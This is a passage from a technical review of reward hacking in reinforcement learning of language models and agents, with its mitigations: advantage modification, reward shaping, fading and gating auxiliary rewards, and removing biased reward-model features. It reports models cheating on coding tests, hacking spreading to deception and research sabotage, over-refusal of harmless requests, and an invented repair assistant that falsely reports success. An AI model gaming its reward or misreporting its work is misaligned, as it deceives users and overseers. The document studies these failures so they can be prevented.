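Their method, Advantage Modification, lowers an answer's reward before GRPO calculates its advantage. Let z be the answer's shortcut score relative to its group, in standard deviations. When z is positive, one version subtracts αz from the reward, and the other multiplies the reward by 1 − ασ(z), where σ rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1.

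With α set to 2, the multiplying version removes all the reward from an answer only just above the group's average and cuts the reward for a successful cheat with z = 1 from 3.5 points to −1.6. Subtraction would leave that cheat with 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for a wrong answer. Multiplication with α set to 1 would leave it with 0.9. The drop from 0.9 to −1.6 may be why cheating in Phi-4-mini fell from 84 to 25 per cent when Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2.

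The table gives percentages after training. Solved problems exclude any gain from cheating.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no remedy | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Shortcut score, subtracted | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Shortcut score, multiplied | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
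| No loophole, no remedy | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The multiplying version did best on both measures, but it left considerable cheating and recovered only part of the lost programming ability. It did little harm when the loophole was closed. Phi-4-mini then solved 15.0 per cent of problems with the method and 15.2 per cent without it. In Qwen3-4B, with the loophole open, the method reduced cheating from 79.0 to 18.1 per cent and raised the share of problems solved from 11.5 to 20.1 per cent.

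Scoring each answer relative to its group may be a weakness, because once most answers in a group cheat, many of them will score below average and keep their full reward. The paper also says that the score comes from the last token of the prompt. This is probably inaccurate, because that token's activations are the same for every answer to a problem and could not distinguish between them.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that does not require scoring answers. It adds a term to the training objective that keeps the model's predictions of the prompt's words close to those of the original model, without constraining its answers. This is meant to stop training from changing how the model represents the task. Across three tasks, cheating stayed below 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent under standard training.

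### Whether cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, linked reward hacking to deception and the sabotage of research. According to *Steering RL Training*, they found that penalties based on an exact monitor were effective at preventing this spread in a large model. Inoculation prompting also reduced it, but they did not examine how the prompting affected the model's performance or whether the model still cheated on tests.

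Penalties based on a partial monitor may offer less protection. Ward and colleagues took the models they had trained on arithmetic puzzles and gave them Leetcode problems with visible tests. The penalised model wrote the expected answers directly into its code in 28.8 per cent of cases (with a standard error of about 10 points), compared with 8.8 per cent for the starting model, even though the puzzles had offered no chance to cheat this way. The model trained with GRAFT did so in 30.8 per cent of cases before its forget adapter was deleted and 7.6 per cent afterwards, so the adapter had learned something more general than one trick. But in four of five variants whose prompts differed more from the training task, the GRAFT model cheated about as often as the starting model even with the adapter in place, and deleting the adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

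## Auxiliary rewards that help learning and then mislead it

The coding models cheated to earn the main reward for their task. Agents can also go wrong by collecting smaller rewards along the way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course but earn nothing directly for progress. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

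The points were the game's own score, but they show why designers add auxiliary rewards. If only crossing the finishing line earned a reward, an untrained agent steering at random would almost never earn one, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Targets along the route provide feedback much sooner. They mislead the agent because it can collect them repeatedly without getting closer to the finish. Deleting the points would have stopped the circling but left the agent with no reward at all. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or adding human feedback.

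### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of auxiliary reward that an agent cannot exploit by going in circles. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to its goal. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

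F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is the fraction of a race course that a boat has completed, and ignore discounting. Moving from 20 to 30 per cent of the course earns 0.1, and drifting back loses 0.1, so a full circle earns nothing.

To find the effect on a whole episode, add up the discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

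The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the first of these terms is zero, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes when that term disappears. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, designers can make it zero by giving every terminal state a potential of zero. Otherwise an agent could gain extra reward by ending the episode in a high-potential state, because no later step would cancel the bonus.

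Time limits can break this condition. Training often stops episodes after a fixed number of steps, when the agent may be in a state with any potential (*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, 2023). The resulting error can be small. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) used a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, so the error was at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential.

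Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless designers know more about the environment, no other kind of bonus for moving between states is sure to preserve the best policy, apart from a simple rescaling of the original reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus that rewarded an agent for getting closer to its goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The agent could collect bonuses with a discounted value of about 2 by going back and forth between two neighbouring squares. A direct route to the goal gave it less than 1 for reaching the goal, plus at most about 1 in bonuses. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

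### What deleting a shaping reward can change

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, so it cannot suppress a strategy that is already optimal. The invented repair assistant's three strategies all start from the same request, so shaping would add the same amount to their totals of 11, 9.5 and 8, and deception would still have the highest total. The 2-point bonus for showing test results could change the order only because it is not potential-based, so no later step cancels it.

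Deleting a potential-based term cannot change the best strategy either, but it can change how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. Deleting the term is therefore equivalent to removing the potential from the initial estimates, where it may or may not have helped the agent learn.

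Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two shaping potentials in a grid where a line of lava with one gap separates the agent from its goal. Agents learned faster than without shaping when the potential was minus the shortest walking distance to the goal. They learned no faster when it used straight-line distance and ignored the lava, so removing that potential would have caused no detectable loss in performance.

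The straight-line potential also more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but it must also be 0 in the lava, because falling in ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and finishing earn the same total shaping reward, and only finishing earns the task reward, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has not yet learned this may respond to the larger immediate reward. Removing the shaping term would not change the optimal policy but might make the agent safer while it learns.

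### Fading a process reward

An auxiliary reward for each good step usually has no such guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts or delay their end. Even a bonus given only once, for reaching a milestone, can change which route an agent takes.

Designers can limit the damage by phasing out the auxiliary reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm that gradually shrinks the shaping reward, so that the agent maximises only the original reward by the end of training.

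*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested this on a language model that edits film trailers. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, inspects clips with software tools and has up to 100 turns to complete a task. Each task is to select shots, order them, trim them, or finish the sound and transitions. The result receives an outcome score between 0 and 1, based on the film's real trailer, a judge model or both. An agent that delivers nothing scores 0.

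One version of the agent trained on the outcome score alone, with GRPO comparing eight attempts at each task. Two other versions also received a process reward, in which a different judge model scored each turn. New relevant information, a verified correction or a useful edit earned 1, routine work earned 0, and errors or pointless repetition earned −1. The advantage of each turn was then

outcome advantage + λ × process advantage,

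where the process advantage compares a turn's score with the scores of the same-numbered turn in the other attempts.

For one of these versions, λ stayed at 0.5 throughout the 50 training updates. For the other, it stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then fell to zero by update 30, following the formula

λ = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³,

where u is the number of the update. Most of the reduction came early, with λ at 0.36 by update 21 and 0.06 by update 25.

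The table gives average results on 81 new tasks, with four attempts at each. The final column shows how many attempts ran out of turns or hit another limit.

| Training | First three task types | Sound and transitions | All tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome score only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
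| Fixed process reward | about 0.41 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Faded process reward | 0.568 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome score fell. On the first three task types, this agent averaged 70 to 85 turns, while the agent trained on outcomes alone averaged 32 to 38. It kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. The judge's rules may have encouraged this, since looking at new material could earn 1 even when the agent needed to finish, while writing out a valid file earned nothing by itself.

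Training on the outcome alone is equivalent to removing the process reward from the start. On the first three task types, it averaged 0.559, about the same as fading's 0.568. The agent trained with fading was slightly worse at selecting and trimming shots and better at ordering them. On sound and transitions, however, fading raised the untrained model's score by 0.141, and outcome-only training raised it by 0.050.

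Zhao and colleagues suggest that the process reward helped most there because long attempts mix good and bad turns. Their judge rated 17 per cent of the untrained model's turns on these tasks as good and 36 per cent as bad. On the other three types of task, it rated no more than about 12 per cent as bad. An outcome score encourages or discourages every turn in an attempt alike, while a process reward can treat good and bad turns differently.

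The experiment used one training seed per version, so the gap of 0.009 on the first three types is too small to mean much, and even the larger gain needs to be replicated. The researchers also chose when to fade the reward after seeing what went wrong with the fixed weight. A developer with a new task would have to work out when to fade it, for example by watching for the outcome score to fall while the process reward rises.

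Fading out the process reward did not completely undo what the agent had learned from it. Twenty updates after λ reached zero, the agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the agent that had never received a process reward, and it hit a limit more often. It also wrote longer reasoning, which may have helped with sound and transitions. Both good and bad habits can remain after the reward that produced them is removed.

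### Removing all the auxiliary rewards

In the trailer task, the agent could learn from the outcome score alone. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training models on a small budget, reports a case where the main reward was not enough. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching for information. Its main reward was F1, which measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one. Auxiliary terms rewarded answers grounded in evidence and penalised the cost of searching, redundant searches and invalid actions.

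These terms misled the agent when Verma simply added them to the main reward. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of new questions answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and with the maximum length doubled it still collapsed at step 1,416.

Removing all the auxiliary terms also failed. With F1 as the only reward, the agent searched more and more without answering better, learning collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. According to the book, a single reward pushes the policy in only one direction, so learning stalls once the model has gained what it can from that reward. With several different rewards, the model is less likely to exhaust them all at the same time.

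A simpler possible explanation for the extra searches is that the removed terms included the penalties for searching. This would also explain why removal had the opposite effect in the trailer task, where the agent received the auxiliary reward for activity. Without that reward, it made 52 tool calls per attempt instead of 166.

Removing one component at a time could test these explanations, but Verma had not completed those experiments:

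| Component removed | State of the experiment |
|---|---|
| Grounding in evidence | Ran out of memory at about step 618 |
| Cost of searching | Paused at about step 250 |
| Redundant searches | Waiting to start |

The book lists no experiment that removes only the penalty for invalid actions. Verma considers the evidence for the grounding reward moderate and draws no firm conclusion about the other two. The results therefore suggest that this agent needed some of its auxiliary rewards, but they don't show which ones.

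### Why the easier reward wins

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on other tasks, in mathematics and programming, and found that a main reward can be enough on its own. They also studied why adding a second reward can pull a model away from its main task, even when both rewards are reasonable.

Their analysis uses a primary reward, such as one for a correct answer, and an auxiliary reward, such as one for a short answer. Each is either 0 or 1. The model can follow one of two useful strategies:

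| Strategy | Chance of the primary reward | Chance of the auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the auxiliary reward | η | 1 |
| Favour the primary reward | η + (1 − η)ρ | η |

Here η measures how often one answer can earn both rewards, and ρ measures how reliably the model succeeds at the main task when it cannot earn both. If the two rewards have equal weight, the auxiliary strategy's lead in expected reward is

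(1 + η) − [2η + (1 − η)ρ] = (1 − η)(1 − ρ).

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. If η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the primary strategy answers correctly 91 per cent of the time and the auxiliary strategy 10 per cent, but the auxiliary strategy has a higher average reward, 1.1 compared with 1.01. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that GRPO then settles on the auxiliary strategy from any starting point, in an idealised version of training without random sampling.

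Reducing the weight on an auxiliary reward may not weaken its effect, because GRPO divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem, none of them correct and four of them short. If a short answer earns 1, the short answers have an advantage of 1 and the others −1. If a short answer earns only 0.1, the differences and the standard deviation are both a tenth as large, so the advantages are still 1 and −1. On problems that the model cannot solve, a small reward for brevity therefore teaches it to be brief just as strongly as a large one.

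Li, Woo and colleagues tested this on two Qwen3 models. One experiment gave the auxiliary reward to answers under 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Another gave it to negative final answers, although only about 5 per cent of the problems had a negative correct answer. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward | 4B model: brevity | 4B model: average length with brevity reward | 4B model: negative answers | 1.7B model: negative answers |
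|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Auxiliary reward only for correct answers | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

With equal weights, the larger model responded to the brevity reward with bare guesses of about nine tokens. Reducing the auxiliary weight to 0.1 kept it from learning to give negative answers, but in the smaller model lower weights only delayed the collapse. A Lagrange multiplier, which had worked well in Safe RLHF, did not prevent the collapse either.

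These auxiliary rewards were artificial, but commercial systems can have similar problems. In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a "reward tug-of-war" in a model that explains terms on shopping pages. Late in training, one objective can keep improving while others get worse.

### Paying the auxiliary reward only for success

The last row of the table uses a gate, which makes the auxiliary reward depend on the primary one. With a primary reward R_P and an auxiliary reward R_A, the combined reward is

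R = R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ).

When λ is 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. The model therefore no longer gains from giving short wrong answers. On the 4-billion-parameter model, training with the gate shortened answers by 44 per cent compared with training on correctness alone, but the share of problems solved fell from 0.634 to 0.581. Deleting the brevity reward would avoid that loss but also give up the shorter answers.

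Results in programming were similar. Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. Training with equal weights taught the model to write programs that exit immediately. The 4-billion-parameter model solved only 10.8 per cent of problems. With the gate, it solved 58.5 per cent, close to the 59.3 per cent it reached with the correctness reward alone.

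Designers have to decide which reward is primary. Li, Woo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model briefly on each reward and chose the reward that changed the model least, reasoning that a large change may indicate a shortcut. The correctness reward changed the model least every time. They caution that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches what the designers want.

Verma used a gradual gate for the search agent because F1 gives partial credit. The gate multiplies the auxiliary terms by F1 × σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. But it works only if the agent gives at least partly correct answers often enough, since otherwise the auxiliary terms have almost no effect.

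The formula also cancels the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so an agent that fails is not penalized for its unnecessary searches. Designers may therefore want to gate only the bonuses and always apply the penalties.

### When to delete, fade or gate

Deleting the auxiliary reward is the simplest choice if the agent can learn from the main reward and the designers do not want the auxiliary behaviour for its own sake. In three of the four trailer tasks, deleting the process reward from the start would have avoided the need to judge every turn, with little or no loss in the outcome score. But deletion can make the agent worse if it rarely earns the main reward at first, or if the auxiliary term restrains it, as a penalty for searching does.

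Fading is a better choice when the auxiliary reward helps the agent discover a strategy that the main reward can then sustain. Fading does not help if the unwanted strategy also earns the most under the main reward, as bluffing can in Liar's Poker.

Gating is useful when designers want the finished agent to have the quality that an auxiliary reward encourages. Fading out a brevity reward would remove the incentive to be brief, whereas gating keeps that incentive for correct answers. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Li, Woo and colleagues compared fading with gating on the same task, so their results do not show which reduces performance less.

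A gate stops deception only if deception fails the gate's test. Suppose the repair assistant receives its approval reward in proportion to its task score, with the full amount for a score of 6. Plain honesty still earns 8, honest explanation earns about 9.2, and deception earns 10. Deception earns the most because the assistant still does most of the repair when it deceives, so the gate doesn't withhold enough of the approval reward. To stop deception, the gate would have to depend on whether the report is accurate, and somebody would have to check that.

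## Finding and removing the responsible part of a learned reward model

Designers could delete, fade or gate the brevity and process rewards because they had added those rewards themselves. They can't do this directly with a learned reward model, which is a neural network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers to give the preferred answer the higher score. If people tend to prefer long or confident answers, some of the score will reward length or confidence. The network returns only one number, so designers have to separate that part from the rest of the score before they can remove it.

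### A second head that absorbs length

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) removed the part of a learned reward model that favoured long answers. Language models trained on human preferences often become wordier without becoming better, because raters tend to prefer long answers. In the experiment's test data, people preferred the longer answer in 66 per cent of pairs.

A reward model is usually a language model with a final linear layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. Chen and colleagues gave theirs two heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Training minimises the sum of three losses:

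- The ranking loss is −log σ(R_preferred − R_rejected), where R = r_Q + r_L and σ is the logistic function. It makes the two heads together predict which answer people chose.
- The length loss is |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L), where L is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ is the correlation across a batch. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head does not track it at all.
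- The orthogonality loss is |W_Q · W_L|, where W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. It pushes them to use separate directions in the representation.

Setting all the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy the last two losses, so Chen and colleagues normalise the weights. They discard the length head before reinforcement learning and train the agent on r_Q alone.

The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 in an ordinary reward model to 0.01 in the quality head, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. But some bias remained. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the quality head scored it higher 45.4 per cent of the time, which is better than the ordinary model's 39.3 per cent but worse than guessing. Combined with its accuracy on the other pairs, this implies that the quality head scored the longer answer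 higher in about 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary model. The correlation may show less bias because it pools answers to different questions, whereas each pair compares two answers to the same question.

Chen and colleagues then trained agents on each reward and compared agents whose answers had similar average lengths, because GPT-4, which judged the answers, also favours long ones. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, agents trained on the quality head did better, even though training the others involved length penalties, caps on extreme rewards and a wider search over training settings. Eight students who rated a sample of answers also preferred the agents trained on the quality head. On four benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness, the two groups differed by less than 1 point at equal lengths, so removing the length head did not measurably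 reduce performance on these benchmarks.

This method works only if designers already know the fault and can measure it. They can measure length by counting tokens, but no similar count exists for flattery or false confidence. Two later papers build more structure into the reward model from the start, which requires training a new one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates factors that should determine the reward from those that should not, such as length and style. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the reward from a sparse set of factors.

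### Reconstructing the reward from behaviour

Beigi and colleagues assume that nobody has access to the reward model used to train a language model. They can only collect answers from the finished model and from the version before reinforcement learning. They infer what training rewarded from the differences between the two sets of answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises a model for drifting from its original behaviour. With that penalty, the best policy is the original policy reweighted by the reward:

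π_trained(answer) = π_original(answer) × exp(R / β) / Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. If training made an answer much more likely, the answer must have had a high reward. But calculating Z would mean summing over every possible answer.

Beigi and colleagues avoid this by turning the problem into a guessing task. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the original, and they train a small network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network gives each answer a score R, and the probability that it picks answer i is

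exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(R₀) + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R₄)].

Both Z and the original probabilities cancel out of this formula. If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the other four score 0, the network picks it with probability 7.4 / 11.4, or about 65 per cent. The scores that make these guesses most accurate are the reconstructed reward. Adding the same amount to every answer's score for a prompt would not change the guesses, so the method recovers only the differences in reward between answers.

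To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained models on five known reward models and tried to recover each reward from behaviour alone. The reconstructed and real rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, and they ranked the two answers differently in roughly one pair in seven. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons with the originals, so the reconstruction captured most of what training had rewarded.

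### Splitting the score into features

The reconstructed reward is still a single number, but its final layer is linear:

R = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations just before the score, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Individual activations rarely have a clear meaning, because networks spread each concept over many activations and use each activation for many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates these concepts. It learns a large dictionary of features and describes each list of activations using only a few of them. The encoder decides how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the original list:

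h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + constant

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, which is zero for most features, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. Training minimises the difference between h and its reconstruction. Beigi and colleagues also penalise errors that would change the reward, so that the dictionary concentrates on features that affect the reward.

Putting the decoder's formula into the linear layer gives

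R ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + ω₃f₃ + … + c, where ωᵢ = w · dᵢ.

Each product ωᵢfᵢ is one feature's contribution to the reward. The result is a weighted sum of reward components, like one a designer might write, except that the components come from inside the network.

Suppose the reward for the invented repair assistant splits into three features: evidence from tests (weight 2), clear explanation (weight 1), and assurances of success (weight 1.5). The table shows how much each feature contributes to the scores of two reports on a failed repair.

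| Report | Evidence | Explanation | Assurance | Total | Total with assurance set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Claims success | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 6.5 | 2 |

The false report scores higher on the full reward because of its assurances. When the contribution from those assurances is set to zero, the honest report scores 3 points higher.

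### Identifying the features behind reward hacking

To decide which features to remove, Beigi and colleagues collect about 100 to 500 answers that earned high rewards but were bad. They calculate each feature's average contribution to these answers, H̄, and compare it with the feature's usual contribution:

H = (H̄ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the contribution over ordinary answers. The method flags a feature if H is above 2 and H̄ is positive. In the invented example, assurance contributes 4.5 on average to false reports, while its contribution to ordinary answers has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Its H is therefore 3.5 / 1.5, or about 2.3, and the method flags it. Explanation contributes as much to false reports as to ordinary answers, so its H is 0. Without this comparison, the method would flag any feature that raises the score of most answers,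 including useful features.

Beigi and colleagues looked for three kinds of reward hacking. The first was in an artificial setting, where the model trained on an imperfect proxy for a known reward that stood in for true quality. The other two were wordiness and the refusal of harmless requests. The flagged features contributed more in total to the hacked answer than to the normal one in 86 to 91 per cent of comparisons. The proxy reward alone identified the hacked answer in 68 to 72 per cent, and simple rules such as checking length did so in 58 to 79 per cent. Precision is above 90 per cent according to the abstract, but 78 to 84 per cent in the detailed results, which average it over different settings of the detector.

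### Four repairs

Flagging a feature changes only the description of the reward. Developers must then retrain the agent to change it, whereas in gradient routing they delete part of the agent. Beigi and colleagues tried four ways of retraining. One optimises the clean part of the reward alone, and another subtracts a multiple of the hacking part. A third maximises the clean part while using an adjustable multiplier to limit the hacking part to about 10 to 20 per cent of its original average.

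The last repair needs no reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the developers keep the one that scores best after they subtract the hacking part from its score. If that answer's hacking part is large, they discard it as well. They then train the model to imitate the remaining answers. This takes 5 to 10 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 to 50 for the other repairs.

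The table compares the repairs with the original training and with an ordinary length penalty. The first two columns come from the artificial setting, where "excess" means the proxy reward minus the true reward. The last three columns are percentages.

| Training | True reward | Excess | Wins at equal length | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0 | 23.4 | 89.8 |
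| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2 | 16.8 | 89.0 |
| Hacking part deleted | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5 | 10.8 | 90.8 |
| Hacking part subtracted | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2 | 8.2 | 91.2 |
| Hacking part limited | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5 | 8.8 | 90.9 |
| Imitation of clean answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8 | 11.5 | 90.2 |

Deleting the hacking part removed two thirds of the excess, and subtracting it removed 78 per cent, so most of the benefit came from no longer rewarding the flagged features, and penalising them added a little more. The proxy reward, which is the sum of the first two columns, fell from 5.38 to 4.83 after deletion, while the true reward rose by 0.69.

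Beigi and colleagues report that the repaired models kept their capabilities within 3 per cent of the original, but the knowledge and mathematics benchmark scores they publish are for the models used to test the reconstruction, not the repaired ones. The table does show that the repaired models still refused harmful requests. None of the three settings involved deception, so the experiments don't show whether the method can find a feature that rewards lying.

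### Correcting the choice among answers

Designers who have the reward model can apply a sparse autoencoder to it directly. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *Causal Reward Adjustment* with two process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. A language model proposes several next steps, the reward model scores the partial solutions, and a search program continues from the four with the highest scores. Some scores are badly wrong. One step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, scored 0.973.

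Song and colleagues labelled steps that were wrong but highly scored and compared them with all other steps. For each feature, they divided the difference in average activation between the two groups by its standard error. They selected features for which the absolute value of this t-statistic exceeded 4.

They do not set these features to zero. Instead, they use backdoor adjustment, a method from causal inference, which scores each step several times with the feature set to different values:

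adjusted score = Σ P(z) × (score with the feature set to z)

P(z) is how often the feature has the value z across all steps. The method scores every step with this same mixture of values, so an unusual amount of the feature cannot raise a step's score. In the repair example, suppose assurance has an activation of 0 in half of all reports, 1 in a quarter and 3 in a quarter. Its average is 1, so both reports receive 1.5 for assurance, and the totals become 6.5 for the honest report and 3.5 for the false one. The gap is 3 points, the same as when assurance was set to zero, because the contributions add up. Song and colleagues edit features in earlier layers, which later layers can combine in more complicated ways, so the two methods can rank steps differently in that case.

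Across six combinations of language model and reward model, average accuracy rose from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent on MATH (competition problems) and from 77.9 to 79.5 per cent on GSM8K (school problems). The correction lowered the scores of wrong but highly scored steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected the others. Editing randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so it mattered which features were edited.

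These gains come entirely from better selection, because neither the language model nor the reward model is retrained. The language model proposes the same flawed steps as before, but the search is less likely to keep them. About half of the wrong answers in the experiments involved a flawed step with a high score, so the correction can have fixed only a minority of them. In some cases, the language model may not have proposed a correct step for the search to choose. However, the language model cannot learn to exploit the corrected score, because it does not train on it.

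### Features that also carry useful information

In the repair example, the assurance feature is useful when the repair has worked. A report that states this scores 4 for evidence, 1 for explanation and 1.5 for assurance, a total of 6.5. A vaguer report that never states the result scores 4, 1.2 and 0, a total of 5.2. Removing the assurance feature changes the totals to 5 and 5.2, so the assistant earns more reward for the vaguer report, which leaves users unsure whether their software works.

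In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in reward models that favour answers with headings, lists and bold text. They wrote 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one formatted and one plain, and found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting. They then set those features to zero in six reward models.

Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on pairs where the wrong answer had the better formatting and fell by 5.1 points on pairs where the right answer did. The models had judged some of those latter pairs correctly only because of the formatting, so a better estimate of the real loss is the 1-point drop on pairs where both answers had the same formatting.

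The loss was much larger when Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in one reward model, Skywork, and removed them from another, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on pairs with the same formatting fell from 73.8 to 63.4 per cent, whereas removing features chosen for Tulu itself left it at 73.6 per cent. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu also uses the Skywork features to judge whether an answer is clear and well organised. A list of harmful features may therefore be unsafe to reuse, even in a reward model built on the same base.

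Removing the effect of formatting without a sparse autoencoder did far more damage. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference in activations between formatted and plain answers, overall accuracy fell to between 48 and 60 per cent, close to chance. In Skywork, the subtraction reversed the bias. The model was right in 81.5 per cent of cases when the wrong answer had the better formatting, but in only 20.8 per cent when the right answer did.

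Some of the features that Beigi and colleagues removed may also have had good uses. Of the 22 features they linked to wordiness, 5 represented unnecessary caveats, and 7 of the 19 linked to excessive refusal represented deference and hedging. But an honest answer sometimes needs a caveat. GPT-4o named these features after reading passages from hacked answers only, so a feature that also appears in honest answers would still have been named for its bad use. The published tests measured wordiness, refusals and overall quality, so they might not show whether a model had become less candid about its uncertainty.

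*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) points out that suppressing a fixed set of features may not suit every input. It instead trains a small network to adjust each answer's score according to all the features present. The network learns from examples of correct preferences, so its corrections depend on the quality of those examples.

### Wrong labels

All the methods that search for harmful features depend on labelled examples, and wrong labels can make them miss a harmful feature or flag a harmless one. In the repair example, suppose half of the reports labelled as false are ordinary honest ones. Assurance then contributes an average of 2.75 to the reports labelled as false instead of 4.5, H falls from 2.3 to about 1.2, and the method no longer flags assurance.

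Labels that accurately reflect reward can also be misleading about its cause. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes 1,000 high-reward solutions labelled as good reasoning and 1,000 low-reward solutions labelled as bad. The high-reward solutions were also longer, so a feature that separates the two groups may respond to length or completeness rather than to sound reasoning.

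The same problem affects *Causal Reward Adjustment*. A feature that is more active on wrong but highly scored steps may only reflect a difficult topic on which both models make mistakes. The published rule also selects features that are much less active on those steps, some of which may indicate good reasoning. The gain in accuracy suggests that the selected features did more harm than good overall, but not that each one was harmful.

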